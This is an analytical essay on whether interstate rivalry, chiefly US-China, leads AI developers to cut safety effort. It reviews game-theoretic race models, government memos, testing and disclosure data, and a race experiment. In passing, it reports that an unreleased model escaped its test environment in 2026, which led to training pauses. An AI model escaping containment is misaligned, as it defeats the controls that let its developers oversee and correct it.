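# Does interstate tension make AI developers cut safety corners?

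## What would it mean for interstate tension to make developers cut corners?

AI companies test whether their models can help someone make a weapon or break into computers, and whether the models act against instructions. Testing takes time and money, and many researchers argue that rivalry between states, above all between the United States and China, leads companies to test less. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes the usual argument that a race would leave less time for work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend) and would draw resources away from safety research.

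*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. "Competitive dynamics" tied for the highest mean severity, 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if existing practices continued. But the questionnaire defined the risk as competition "by AI developers or state-like actors", so the ratings don't separate fear of Google racing OpenAI from fear of Washington racing Beijing. Better diplomacy might ease the rivalry between governments without affecting the one between companies.

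In the US-China rivalry, American companies are advancing the frontier of AI with closed models and huge data centres, while Chinese companies spread cheaper, open models and cannot legally buy the most advanced American-designed chips. President Trump resists regulation on the ground that it would help China, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, want both a US lead and cooperation with China on safety. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in November 2026 but gave the public few details, as Thorbecke complained in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Scholars dispute whether China is racing at all, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that it is. Even if China isn't racing, an American company that believes it is can still hurry because of that belief.

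### The causal claim

Interstate tension means hostility or perceived threat between governments, as distinct from competition between firms for customers. Safety effort means the money, computing power, staff time and delay that a developer spends on making a system safe and testing it. The claim is that the same developer would have spent more safety effort had relations between the states been better. If S is safety effort, T is tension and C is commercial pressure, then

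$$S(T_{high}, C) < S(T_{low}, C)$$

with the developer, the system and C identical on both sides. A developer for which this holds is cutting a corner because of interstate tension.

Spending figures alone cannot establish whether tension made a developer cut corners, because they don't include what it would have spent without the tension. A company might double its safety staff during a diplomatic crisis and still be cutting corners, if it would have tripled them in calmer years. Another might halve its testing time for reasons unrelated to China.

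The argument also leans on the safety-performance trade-off, the assumption that a developer loses speed or capability when it spends effort on safety. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* shows how much weight this assumption can bear. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), each country maximises

$$U_i = m_i - \psi m_j$$

where m is a country's AI capability and ψ measures rivalry, meaning how much the other side's capability hurts. If alignment work slows the growth of capability, each country does best to cut it to the minimum. Yet ψ does less here than it appears to. Country i's alignment work does not change m_j, so extra alignment work lowers U_i at any value of ψ, including zero. The formula gives safety no value of its own, and the trade-off alone drives it out.

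Some safety work does slow AI development. In August 2026, after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" from new security standards. Other safety work pays for itself, because customers want a model that follows instructions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists the benefits of reliable systems, along with liability and coordination, among the things that can stop competition from reducing safety. If interstate tension does reduce safety, it should therefore first affect work that slows a developer down and wins it no customers, such as long tests and pauses.

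### How to observe safety effort

Testing time is probably the simplest measure, but it doesn't show whether a shorter test was more efficient or less thorough. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers days to evaluate its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient. That is a fair objection to counting days, but not a complete one, because testers found some of GPT-4's worrying capabilities only after two months (TechBriefly, *OpenAI speeds AI testing sparks safety concerns*, 2025).

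The shares of computing power and staff that a developer devotes to safety are closer measures of what it gives up. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the model activity it watches. But The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* pointed out that the company did not disclose how much of its total computing it monitors, so outsiders cannot convert the figure into a share of the total. Staff shares are also hard to measure, because an engineer who hardens a training cluster might belong to a security, research or safety team. OpenAI also expects its models to do most security work soon, and a headcount would then miss most of the effort.

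Developers can test their models without publishing the results, so low or falling disclosure doesn't prove that they tested less. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, of which only 3.6% came with a safety report from the developer. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades what developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40, according to a Fudan University analysis of the 2026 AI Index. However, Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) observes that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly call for private disclosure. In China, the state-linked institute CAICT has run safety tests on domestic models and anonymised most of the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

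Reports can mislead in the other direction too. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades AI companies, found a persistent gap between the companies' practice and their published safety frameworks, which are their own rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs.

A delay is harder to fake, because the developer gives something up by waiting. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It later halted the release of a new model over safety concerns (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*). But a delay may have little to do with interstate tension. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, attributes the training pause to the escaped model, and relations with China had not improved beforehand. So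 a developer can slow down while tension is high, though nobody can observe whether it might have paused for longer had tension been lower. Outsiders also miss delays that companies never announce, and may mistake a shortage of chips for caution.

### Four routes from a government to a developer

**Military demand.** A government that feels threatened buys AI for its armed forces and can set the terms. Pete Hegseth, who heads the US defence department (now called the Department of War), wrote in a January 2026 strategy memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). The memo lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that officials must remove. It also sets a primary criterion for purchases, which is that a new model can be deployed within 30 days of its public release. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes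 Barriers to Efficient AI Development* records that Hegseth also called such barriers "operational risks" in a speech.

A government is unlikely to state the mechanism much more directly than this in writing. But the 30-day period starts at public release, so it first limits the time for the department's own testing. It affects the developer's pre-release testing only if the developer changes its schedule to please the buyer.

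**Governments may withhold or weaken regulation.** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that countries may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow domestic development if they think other countries are not adopting comparable ones. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* summarises a debate in which one team argued that technological inferiority is the most dangerous risk of all, so the country cannot wait for proper legislation. Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety testing before release, warned on a campaign website that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Interstate tension leads to corner-cutting by this route only if the rule would have passed without the China argument and would have required more than developers were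 already doing.

The United States imposed sweeping export controls on chips to China in October 2022. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo describes them as the defensive side of a policy that also pushed American companies forward. The controls could increase or reduce safety work. A Chinese developer short of chips has to take computing power for safety tests away from training. An American developer with a longer lead could spend some of it on safety, as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed in 2024, or could continue at the same pace. The controls may also add to the tension. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American restrictions and China's responses as snowballing.

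Interstate tension can lead developers to cut corners through their own fear, without any government acting. If a company's leaders believe that whoever builds very advanced AI first will dominate, they may accept a risk of accident to avoid a Chinese victory. Rendall and colleagues think this could push even responsible actors to cut corners. The pressure depends on how bad the leaders would find a rival's *safe* victory, which people who model technology races call enmity. But fear does not have to lead to less testing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that China could surpass the United States militarily if it builds powerful AI first. He has responded by calling for tighter chip controls and, in September 2026, for slower AI development.

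### How tension could raise safety effort

Governments that fear each other also secure and inspect AI systems, and some of that is safety work. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered agencies to make frontier models available to national security staff "without delay". It also requires the systems agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and calls for standard testing methods, a test range and joint exercises in which government and company experts attack a model to find its flaws.

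Readers disagree about whether speed or safeguards matter more in the memorandum. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) presents it as a shift from governance first to speed first. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen thinks the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards and makes assurance a term of the contract, while Horowitz doubts that the administration will do what it says.

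If agencies do enforce those terms, a developer that wants the contract has a reason to test more, which may also benefit other customers who use the same model. But one clause could have the opposite effect, because it bars companies from disabling or materially modifying a model that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. A developer that discovered a dangerous flaw would therefore need approval before fixing it.

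A developer that keeps a model secret also gains time to study it, but loses the outside researchers who might have found problems its own staff missed. Some of the extra spending goes to guards and encryption, which stop a rival from stealing a model but do not make it better aligned. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that rivalry brings closer state involvement and tighter controls, while mistrust blocks the verification that joint safeguards would need. The claim that tension makes developers cut corners is therefore about its net effect on safety, which a single hostile memo is not enough to establish.

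### Commercial rivalry as the main confounder

American developers would race one another even if China had no AI industry. A company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, and that competitor may be in the same city. In September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the idea of a coordinated safety pause with staff. The pause would need the agreement of rival AI labs, which Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought might be hard to get.

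The story about OpenAI's shortened tests shows how easily commercial competition and interstate tension can be confused. The Decoder, summarising the Financial Times, named the competitors as Meta, Google and xAI, all American. TechBriefly, covering the same report, named China's DeepSeek. Both may be right, but even TechBriefly's version does not establish that interstate tension played a part. DeepSeek takes users from OpenAI just as Google does, and would still do so if the United States and China were on excellent terms.

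Advances in AI also raise both interstate tension and commercial pressure, because governments grow more afraid of each other's programmes and companies see more money to be made. If safety effort fell over the same years, either the tension or the commercial pressure could explain it.

Developers' stated reasons can't settle whether interstate tension made them cut corners, because citing China is useful in Washington. According to Transformer, Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the merging of economic and security goals a critical asset for American AI firms. Transformer acknowledges that some people who promote the race story sincerely believe it, but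 nobody outside a company can reliably tell which ones.

Tension changes a developer's choices if it is the sincere reason for cutting corners, but not if it is a convenient excuse for corners the developer would have cut anyway. However, a lobbyist who does not believe in the Chinese threat may still persuade a legislator who does, and so defeat a safety rule. Tension would then have lowered safety effort through an insincere argument. Sincerity therefore matters a great deal when the question is whether the developer's own fear leads it to cut corners, but much less when the question is how tension affects regulation.

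### What evidence could separate the two

Testing whether interstate tension makes developers cut corners requires cases where tension varies but commercial pressure stays the same. The ideal comparison would be between two similar developers that sell to the same customers, when only one developer's government faces a hostile rival. Without such a pair, researchers could compare the same developer before and after a sudden diplomatic break or thaw that didn't affect the market.

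There are no such cases in AI. The field has few frontier developers and only one great-power rivalry, and shocks arrive together. On the same day in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI and DeepSeek released its R1 model. American companies then faced looser rules, a new commercial competitor and a new reason to fear China. No before-and-after comparison can separate the effects of these changes, especially when the available measures of safety effort are so patchy.

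We have to rely on indirect evidence. Cold War weapons and space programmes faced a hostile state with almost no consumer market to win, so they come closest to showing the effect of tension alone. Emergency approvals of medicines show how a regulator changes its standards when delay is harmful and no enemy state is involved. Experiments can vary competitive pressure directly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, though they were individuals in a game, with no shareholders or military leaders to answer to. Such comparisons can show that a mechanism exists and the direction of its effect, but they are much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be at an AI company in 2026. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rightly says, the effects of competition "need to be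 established within the setting being assessed". Tension can be isolated most cleanly in a theoretical model, where a modeller can raise the hostility between two competitors and hold everything else constant.

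## What do models of technology races predict when rivals grow more hostile?

Researchers who formally model AI races mostly build on or dispute *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It models several teams, which can be companies or countries, competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team wants to win and can improve its chances by skimping on precautions.

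### A race in which caution costs points

Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins safely, and at e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

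The smaller µ is, the more a team can gain by cutting safety. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, which helps little if capabilities range from 0 to 10 (µ = 10) but a lot if they range from 0 to 0.5 (µ = 0.5).

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. All teams then face the same problem and pick the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team shave a small amount ε off its safety. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the team gains εse/µ. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

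$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

This holds when µ is less than en. When µ is larger, every team chooses s = 1 and there is no risk.

If each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals', it chooses

$$s(x) = \frac{x}{en - e + 1}$$

or 1, if the formula gives more than 1. Strong teams can afford to be careful, and weak ones gamble. The most capable team still wins, so the danger comes from races in which even the best team is weak.

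If all teams have full information, only the gap Δ between the top two matters. To overtake, the runner-up must set its safety below the leader's level, s, by more than Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, it expects (1 − e)s, where e is its enmity toward the leader. The leader can therefore raise its safety until the two payoffs are equal, at s = Δ/e. A leader that is 0.2 ahead of a bitter enemy (e = 1) chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster. With the same lead and e = 0.5, it chooses 0.4 and runs a 60% risk.

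The overall risk for two teams with µ = 1 is as follows.

| What the teams know | Risk at e = 1 | Risk at e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 42% |

In the top row, safety is s = 1/(2e), which is 0.5 for bitter enemies (e = 1) and 1 for half-hostile ones (e = 0.5). In the middle row, the winner's safety is x/2 at e = 1 and x/1.5 at e = 0.5, where x is the winner's capability. The better of two random capabilities averages 2/3, so average safety is 1/3 at e = 1 and 4/9 at e = 0.5. In the bottom row, safety at e = 1 equals the capability gap Δ, which averages 1/3. At e = 0.5, safety is 2Δ for gaps below 0.5 and 1 for wider gaps, for an average of 7/12.

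Halving enmity lowers risk in every row, but by 50 percentage points in one and only 11 in another. The effect also varies within a row. With no information, lowering enmity from e = 1 to e = 0.9 reduces the risk from 50% to 44%, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0 changes nothing because the risk is already zero. High enmity is also not always very dangerous. If µ is 3, so that capability counts for more, two teams with e = 1 run no risk when they know neither team's capability, a 15% risk when each knows only its own, and a 30% risk when each knows both.

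In the model, enmity multiplies the reward for winning, and cutting safety is the only way to win more often, so more enmity could hardly have produced more caution. These results are therefore not evidence that hostility makes developers careless. The model is useful for showing which other conditions matter, and how much.

The model also does not distinguish interstate tension from commercial competition, because e measures how much a team minds losing, not why. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models competing firms, describes competitive underinvestment in safety as a familiar mechanism. In the no-information formula, e and n appear only as a product, so two teams are predicted to take exactly as much care as four teams that are half as hostile.

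### When a small lead may not be enough

In the Oxford model the best score always wins. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add some. Their paper, in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, has two states competing to build a dangerous military technology. They keep the payoffs and the trade-off, but a state with performance k (its capability minus its safety) wins with probability

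$$\Pr(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{\exp(m k_i)}{\exp(m k_i) + \exp(m k_j)}$$

This is a logistic contest in which m is the race's decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning at m = 1, 73% at m = 10 and 99% at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the effect of luck disappears and the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

A state has little reason to skimp on safety if performing slightly better hardly changes its chances of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk rises with decisiveness (m) when states know neither side's capability or only their own, except where the risk is zero. For states that know both capabilities, they prove only that risk is higher when m is extremely large than when it is close to zero. In their simulations of that case, risk rises steeply, then falls slightly once m passes about 20.

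They suggest that decisiveness is low early in a technology's life, when nobody knows which approach will work, and rises as the remaining steps become clear, as they think happened with the atomic bomb. If they are right, the same level of hostility becomes more dangerous as a technology matures. A government that is told victory is near and that a few months' lead will settle everything may also act as though decisiveness were high, even if neither is true.

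In this model, more enmity never leads to more safety, whatever the states know. Its effect depends on how decisive the race is. In a highly decisive race, risk can approach its maximum while enmity is still fairly low, so a modest improvement in relations between two bitter rivals might reduce risk very little.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also give two reasons why enmity might be high. The states may already be rivals, or the technology may be so powerful that losing the race to almost anyone would be dangerous. They doubt that even bitter rivals would cut many corners to get a slightly better fighter jet. The distinction matters for diplomacy, which can improve relations between states but can't make a technology less powerful.

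Knowing how far along a rival is can make a state more or less careful. A state that learns it is far ahead or hopelessly behind has less reason to take risks, but when states learn that the race is close, both drop precautions to get in front. At high decisiveness, the added risk from close races outweighs the caution in lopsided ones. States that know only their own capability are most reckless when they are weak, so a reckless winner requires two weak states. States that know both capabilities are reckless whenever they are close, which happens much more often. If two states' capabilities are random, the chance that both fall in the bottom tenth of the range is 1%, but the chance that they lie within a tenth of the range of each other is 19%.

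At lower decisiveness, openness becomes safer than secrecy. Close rivals who can see each other soon take fewer risks, because a small lead no longer decides the race, while a weak state that can't see its rival keeps taking risks for longer. In a simulation with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, openness is safer only below about m = 6.

Tension between states probably increases secrecy as well as enmity, and the two can have opposite effects on the risk of disaster. In the Oxford model with two teams and µ = 3, half-hostile teams that know each other's capabilities run a 16% risk. If they become bitter enemies but remain open, the risk rises to 30%. If they become bitter enemies and hide their work, so that each knows only its own capability, the risk is 15%, slightly lower than at the start. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy also makes trust and agreements harder, an effect their model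 leaves out.

In the model so far, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser runs dangerous tests along the way. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it is less cautious. If the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, luck plays no part and no state knows anyone's capabilities, including its own, the 50% and 0% in the top row of the table become 75% and 25%. This version seems closer to AI, where developers near the frontier train and test powerful systems even if they never take the lead.

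### Waiting, and the laggard that won't wait

In both of these models each side chooses once, but a real government can also wait until it understands a technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, models two states that learn over time.

In the model, each state has a level of knowledge and moves to the next at random times. In every period it either waits or deploys. A state that deploys early can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides. Waiting is valuable because the danger is gone at the highest level of knowledge, but a state that waits may see its rival deploy first.

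One consequence is risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a technology has become safer. Suppose the weaker version carries a 2% risk of disaster and the powerful version carries 30%, so a cautious state uses the weaker one. Researchers then cut the risk of the powerful version to 10%. If the state now decides the powerful version is worth using, its risk of disaster rises from 2% to 10%, and the research has made the world more dangerous. If the researchers had cut the risk to 1%, everyone would have been safer.

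Stafford and colleagues find that safety improvements help less, or even increase risk, when states are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, because those states can respond by switching to more reckless ones. States hostile enough to be using the riskiest technologies already can't do this, so making the technology safer lowers the risk. Safety research therefore reduces risk most reliably when relations are at their worst. Friendlier states would still face less danger overall, but small safety advances might not make them any safer.

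The other main result is that the laggard, the state that is behind, cuts corners only when hostility is high and it is close enough to have a real chance of winning. It then deploys technology it barely understands, because waiting would probably mean losing to a state it hates. If hostility is moderate or the laggard is not very capable, it holds off from using the risky technology unless it catches up, and the leader has little to fear from it.

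The shared risk then *falls* if the laggard catches up. With better knowledge, the laggard can compete equally well using a version it understands, and it has less reason to rush. This contradicts the intuition that close races are the most dangerous. It also seems to contradict the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a wider gap between two informed teams makes the winner safer. The results differ because the runner-up in Armstrong's model never wins, and so never deploys its reckless design, while in the model by Stafford and colleagues it can win by acting first.

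Hostility therefore changes how a technological gap affects safety. A country that is content to be second may give up and behave safely when it falls behind, whereas a frightened one may risk using whatever AI it has. Whether a larger American lead over China would make AI safer depends on how hostile the two are and how capable China would remain. In all of these models, the leader has room to be careful under some conditions, but safety also depends on what the other side does.

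### Deploying first when everyone shares the ruin

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues against the common hope that a big enough danger from advanced AI would restrain both sides, as the fear of nuclear war did.

The model concerns the moment of deployment. A successful AI is worth V, and deploying it costs I. It is safe with probability π, and otherwise does damage D to each side. If it is safe, the side that did not deploy keeps a share S of the value. The payoffs for the leader L and the follower F are

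$$L = (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I$$

$$F = S\pi V - (1-\pi)D$$

A state deploys once leading pays at least as well as following. The damage term is the same in both lines, so it cancels, and the threshold is

$$V_P = \frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi}$$

D is nowhere in it. A state that asked only whether deployment was worthwhile in itself would wait for L to be above zero, which requires

$$V_S = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{(1-S)\pi}$$

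Let I = 10, π = 0.8, the damage D = 1,000 and the loser's payoff S = 0. A state then deploys to pre-empt its rival if the AI is worth at least 12.5, though deployment has a positive expected value only above 262.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". Doubling the damage to 2,000 raises the second threshold to 512.5 but leaves the first at 12.5, so learning that AI is more dangerous would not make either side wait.

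In this model, the closest parameter to hostility is S, the loser's share of the benefits. A friendly winner might share the benefits, while a hostile one might use its advantage to dominate, so worse relations push S towards zero and bring deployment forward. If S rises from 0 to 0.4, the threshold for deploying rises from 12.5 to 62.5, and at S = 0.5 nobody has a reason to go first.

Hostile governments also tend to distrust each other's competence. Tan considers a state that believes its own AI is more likely to be safe than its rival's. The damage no longer cancels out, because the state thinks deploying first reduces the risk to everyone. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". With the numbers above, a state that gives itself an 80% chance of safety and its rival 79% has a premium of 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, which covers the whole cost of deployment, so its threshold falls to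 zero. In this version, the more a state fears disaster, the sooner it deploys, so publicising the danger could speed up a race.

However, D cancels out only under a strong assumption: the rival deploys at the same moment, with the same odds of disaster, so the follower faces the full risk even if it holds back. If holding back meant that nobody deployed that day, waiting would avoid the risk, and D would matter a lot. Tan acknowledges that in a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, where both sides choose before the race starts, mutual restraint is stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first.

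Much therefore depends on whether one side's restraint affects the other's. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models firms, finds that high risk stops a race when each side can immediately see the other stop, but that with too little trust both race until disaster. So I think Tan's result describes a race that has already gone badly wrong, not every race between hostile states.

### If safety doesn't cost speed

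The safety-performance trade-off is an assumption of all four models. In the Oxford model, it is the minus sign in the score, c − s. Suppose instead that the score is c − ks, where k is the speed lost per unit of safety. The same derivation gives s = µ/(ken), so halving k has the same effect as halving enmity. In the two-team example with no information, it reduces the risk from 50% to zero. If safe systems are as good as unsafe ones or better, k is zero or negative, and every team chooses full safety however much it hates the others.

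Shrinking the trade-off is therefore a second way to intervene, and perhaps an easier one. Cheaper tests and safeguards that don't weaken a model would reduce the effect of hostility even if relations didn't improve.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a race in which developers copy whichever strategy is doing well. Unsafe developers move v times as fast as safe ones, but with probability p they suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. When the race is short and the final prize is large, developers as a group do better by being safe if p is above 1 − 1/v, but safe behaviour spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3v). If unsafe developers are 50% faster, those thresholds are 33% and 78%. When p is between them, unsafe development spreads even though developers as a group would do better by being safe.

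When the risk is below 33%, the extra speed is worth it even for the group as a whole, at least given the benefits included in the model. In a very long race, the income from each step matters more than the distant prize, so safe developers usually do better if setbacks are likely enough or unsafe developers are often caught. A belief that victory is close can therefore cause some of the harm that people attribute to hostility.

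### If a state isn't a single player

Emery-Xu and colleagues, Stafford and colleagues, and Tan treat each state as one decision-maker that chooses its own level of safety. In the United States, however, several developers compete, and no single actor makes that choice. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) list this simplification as a limit of their own two-state model. They note that a governing party also competes with domestic opponents, and that a four-year election cycle can favour choices that harm the country in the long run.

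The Oxford formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Armstrong and colleagues assume equal enmity between all teams, but their no-information derivation also works with each team's average enmity towards its rivals if enmity varies. Suppose two countries have two companies each, and again let µ = 1. Each company has an enmity of 0.5 towards its domestic rival, for commercial reasons, and 1 towards each of its two foreign rivals. The average is 0.83, so each company chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%.

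If relations between the countries improve until developers feel no more enmity toward foreign rivals than domestic ones, average enmity falls to 0.5 and the risk falls to 50%. The same improvement between two unified states would have cut the risk from 50% to zero. Most of the risk remains because of commercial competition, so a government that wanted to eliminate it would have to restrain its own companies as well as improve foreign relations.

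The example also assumes that companies share their governments' hostility. Diplomatic hostility has no direct effect on e for a company that cares only about revenue, and none of these models includes a government that could pass it on through contracts or regulation. Hostility may not affect the person who decides how long to test, and the models describe only what would happen if it did.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies may care more about avoiding disasters than autocracies do. But in their model, a democracy chooses less safety when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because it responds to its rival's corner-cutting.

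### If disaster isn't worse than defeat

These models measure enmity by comparing a state's loss from defeat with its loss from disaster. On the Oxford scale, e is the first loss divided by the second, with both measured from the value of victory. If a government values victory at 1, defeat at 0 and disaster at −1, then e is 0.5. If it values disaster at −9, e is only 0.1. A state can hate its rival and still have low enmity if it fears disaster much more than defeat. e falls when diplomacy makes defeat less frightening or when evidence that AI is dangerous makes disaster more frightening.

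Roussel and colleagues examine the case in which disaster is far worse than defeat. Two states each choose between pausing, which is safe, and racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. In one scenario, the states are equally capable, the race is fairly predictable, and the loser gets nothing. If its rival is pausing, a state then prefers to pause once catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If its rival is racing, it pauses only once that ratio reaches about 8.9. Between those values, it is stable for both states to pause or for both to race, and which happens depends on what each expects the other to do.

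Hostility still matters in this range. If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, the two thresholds drop to 0.8 and 5.9, so the states need less fear of catastrophe to hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) likewise finds, in a model of firms, that sufficiently high disaster risk rules out permanent racing. These results conflict with Tan's because a player that pauses in these models can reduce the danger.

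The assumption could also fail in the other direction. Armstrong and colleagues mention teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, but leave them out of their analysis. Such teams have an enmity above 1. If the no-information formula still holds for two of them with µ = 1, an enmity of 2 gives a 75% risk of disaster.

Greater hostility would also change how a state treats its rival's safety. A state that expects to lose has a payoff of (1 − e) times the rival's safety level. If e is below 1, it benefits when the rival is careful, so it has some reason to share what it knows about preventing accidents. At e = 1 it gains nothing from sharing. Above 1 it is better off if the rival's system fails, so it would have a reason to keep its safety research secret even if sharing did not slow it down.

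## How do people behave when they are put in such a race?

The models above assume that each competitor works out its best move and plays it. People often don't, so this section covers how they behave in a simplified race where they are paid for winning.

### A race for a cash prize

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and matched them in pairs. Each player ran a company racing another company for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more, with 2.4 units against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from then on had a 20% chance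 of being the last. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

Unsafe choices put the winner's money at risk. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything earned in the race, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced half that risk, and a loser faced none.

Under these payoffs, players earn more if both are cautious, but each has an incentive to take a risk. In the 90% group, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each on average, while two who always chose Unsafe would earn 6.8. But against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice is enough to win the whole prize by half a step, and in a nine-round race it adds a risk of only 10%.

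Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted, before collecting any data, that players would be more careful at 90%. The standardised difference between the two groups was −0.03, and researchers usually call 0.2 small. This is surprising because the paper's analysis of four simple strategies implies a sharp change. At 60%, it is stable for both players to be reckless, while at 90% the only stable strategy is to start Safe and then copy the rival. In the other planned test, each player picked one of six gambles before the race, ranging from a sure payment to a very uncertain one. This measure of their taste for risk did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

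The 10% group, which the experimenters added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This is a difference of about 0.3 on the same standardised scale, so players may respond to danger when it is low enough. But 69% of this group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The difference is no longer statistically significant in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk.

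After finding no support for their predictions, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. Such a search is more likely to turn up patterns that arose by chance, so these results deserve less confidence than confirmed predictions would.

The clearest pattern is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had. In the two fullest regressions, the coefficient on a rival's last Unsafe choice is 0.64 and 0.61. If a player has just chosen Safe and would otherwise be equally likely to choose either option, these coefficients imply about a 65% chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival does. In the type of regression that the experimenters had planned in advance, the coefficient is only 0.28 (p = 0.057), which would put the same player's chance at 57%. That regression allows for some pairs being riskier than others throughout, so part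 of the larger estimates may come from differences between pairs rather than from players reacting to each other.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In both full regressions, being further ahead is associated with fewer Unsafe choices, but the association is statistically significant in only one (p = 0.048, against p = 0.113 in the other) and holds only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. If a player has just chosen Unsafe, the estimates link being ahead to slightly *more* Unsafe choices. The word "drives" in the title also implies causation, but the paper warns against reading these associations as causal, because each choice depends on everything both players did earlier.

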